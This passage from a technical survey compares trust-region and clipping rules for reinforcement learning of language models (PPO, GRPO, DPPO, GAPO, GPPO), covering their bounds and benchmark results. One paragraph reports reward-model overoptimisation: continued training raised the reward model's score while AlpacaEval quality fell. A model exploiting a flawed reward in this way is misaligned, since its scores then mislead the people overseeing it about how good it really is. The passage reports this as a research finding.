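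The expected reward cannot change by more than 1, so the bound is useless for long responses. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 for a 4,096-token response would require a KL divergence of at most 6 × 10⁻⁹ per token.

Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions of the text so far adds up token by token, so by Pinsker's inequality their total variation grows only with the square root of the length. This reduces the penalty at 4,096 tokens from 1,677 to 35. If the total KL divergence over the response is 0.01, another version of the bound gives a penalty of 8.2, or 4.1 when the total variation is also known and small. Even 4.1 is more than four times the highest possible reward.

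Qi and colleagues give a second bound without the N² factor. Its penalty is 4R_max times the expected sum of the total variation at each token. Since L is at most 2R_max times the same sum, this bound can limit how much worse an update could make the policy, but it can never show that the update improves it.

The proof also shows that early tokens matter more. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a change at the first token can affect 999 others, while a change at token 900 can affect only 100. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets tighter limits for early tokens and also caps the average divergence so far. Its method had the best average score on maths competition problems at several model sizes. In its theorem, however, the penalty still grows with N². The cap tightens the bound by a constant factor, while the looser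 limits for late tokens weaken it.

### Why probability ratios are a poor measure for tokens

Most recent methods use the PPO clipping rule with a simpler advantage estimate. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several responses to each prompt, and every token's advantage depends on how the reward for its response compares with the group average.

Qi and colleagues argue that clipping restricts the wrong updates when the vocabulary is large. If an update raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio of new to old probability is 100, far above the usual upper limit of 1.2, although the probability has risen by only 0.0099. If another update lowers a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.808. Clipping allows this update because the usual lower limit is 0.8, even though the total variation between the old and new policies is at least 0.19.

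Total variation is half the average of |w − 1| over all tokens, so the ratio w for one sampled token gives only a noisy estimate of it. Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO) instead removes a token's gradient when it would move the ratio further from 1 and the estimated divergence is above a threshold. The simplest estimate is the change in the sampled token's probability, |π_new(a | s) − π_old(a | s)|. Another compares the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens and groups the rest together. Both can underestimate the true divergence, but they performed about equally well. Like clipping, DPPO removes gradients that would push the policy further away but adds none to pull it back.

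The usual threshold is a total variation of 0.15 or 0.2. With a threshold of 0.2 and 16,384 tokens, the theoretical penalty would be about 21 million times the largest reward, so only experiments can justify DPPO.

One experiment used 1,460 maths problems that the initial model could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable method should reach nearly 100% accuracy on them. DPPO did, but methods without a trust region eventually collapsed, despite very low learning rates. At most 0.5% of updates seemed to cause the collapse. Blocking only updates that lowered a token's probability by at least 0.5 in a response with a negative advantage prevented it, but blocking only those that lowered it by at least 0.8 did not.

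The experiment also showed that the choice of π_old matters. Training systems often generate text with one program and calculate gradients with another, and the two can give different probabilities for the same network weights. Some implementations recalculate the old probabilities with the second program and centre the trust region on those. When Qi and colleagues made only this change to DPPO, training collapsed. This is consistent with the theory, because the surrogate must be calculated with the probabilities that generated the data.

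In five larger tests with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher final scores. Qi and colleagues also ran GRPO without clipping for just the tokens with probabilities below 0.1, and learning sped up substantially. This result supports their explanation more directly than the comparison between whole algorithms does.

### Adapting the limit to the advantage or to the token

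Two proposals from autumn 2026 vary the clipping limit. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (GAPO; Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows larger increases in the probability of correct responses to prompts where the model rarely succeeds. It starts from the same exponential reweighting as MPO, π_old exp(A/λ), which gives responses with larger advantages larger ratios. If c of k responses to a prompt are correct, each correct one has an advantage of (k − c)/k. GAPO raises the upper limit linearly with this advantage.

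In the main experiments, the ratio can rise to 1.005 when one response in eight is correct and to 1.003 when all are. These limits apply to the geometric mean of the token ratios, so at 1.005 a response of 1,000 tokens can become 147 times as likely. The derivation concerns the ratio for the whole response, so an exact version of the rule would also depend on response length.

Over three training runs, GAPO solved 18.0% of problems from the 2024 AIME, a US maths competition, compared with 16.2% for a fixed limit of 1.005. It did worse on AMC, another competition set, solving 53.4% against 55.2%. Its average across all six maths benchmarks was only slightly higher, at 38.0% against 37.5%.

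Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, make the limit depend on the token's old probability instead. Their framework, GPPO, combines different divergences with different ways of estimating them from a sampled token. The best version limits the token's old probability times |log w|. With a limit of 0.22, a token with an old probability of 0.5 can have a ratio between 0.64 and 1.55. For a probability of 0.05 the upper limit would be 81, although a separate cap of 10 applied in the experiments. (The printed rule uses −log w without the absolute value, which would set no upper limit at all.)

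They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each rule and report average scores on four maths and four programming benchmarks:

| Method | Limit for each sampled token | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | Ratio from about 0.8 to 1.25 | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| DPPO | Change in probability | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| Best GPPO version | Old probability × size of log w | 41.5 | 59.7 |

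DPPO's lead over GRPO on maths is useful support from a separate research group. The best GPPO version's lead over DPPO on maths is less certain. Cai and colleagues also tested a second rule, based on total variation, which limits the change in the sampled token's probability, as DPPO does. According to their formulas, the two rules can differ only in the threshold, by a factor of two. Yet the second rule scored 36.3 on maths and 54.9 on programming, so differences of two or three points may come from the threshold or from chance.

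Their improvement theorem doesn't settle the choice either. It still contains 1/(1 − γ)², and it requires a limit on the whole distribution in every state, while the algorithm checks one token at a time.

### Training without the reference penalty

Jia et al. and Cai et al. both set the reference penalty to zero. Cai et al.'s model still improved from 8.2 to 41.5 on maths, so a reference penalty is not necessary for large gains when an automatic check supplies the reward. Neither group trained a matched version with the penalty, so their results don't show whether it would have helped or hurt.

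The penalty matters more when the reward comes from a fallible model. Qi and colleagues used DPPO to train a chat model against a reward model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of responses. After 150 steps, its length-adjusted win rate had risen from 59% to 81%. Further training raised the reward model's score from 51 to 70, but later versions did worse on AlpacaEval. A trust region cannot prevent this, because many small updates can take the policy arbitrarily far from where it started.

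People often worry that reinforcement learning makes a model's responses less varied. Jia and colleagues measured variety by the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts. With fixed clipping, this share fell after about 1,000 updates. The reference penalty had zero weight, so it cannot have caused the fall. The share held up when they switched to adaptive limits partway through one run, but declined in the run that kept the fixed limits, so the clipping rule contributed to the loss.

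If every correct response earns the same reward, the closed-form optimum π* keeps their relative probabilities as they were in the reference model, so the penalty should preserve the variety among them. Without the penalty, a policy that always gives the same correct response earns as much as one that gives many different ones, so the objective does nothing to preserve variety. But the penalty can't add variety that the reference model lacks. It also preserves less variety when rewards differ slightly, as a reward model's scores usually do. At τ = 0.02, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is 148 times what it was in the reference model.
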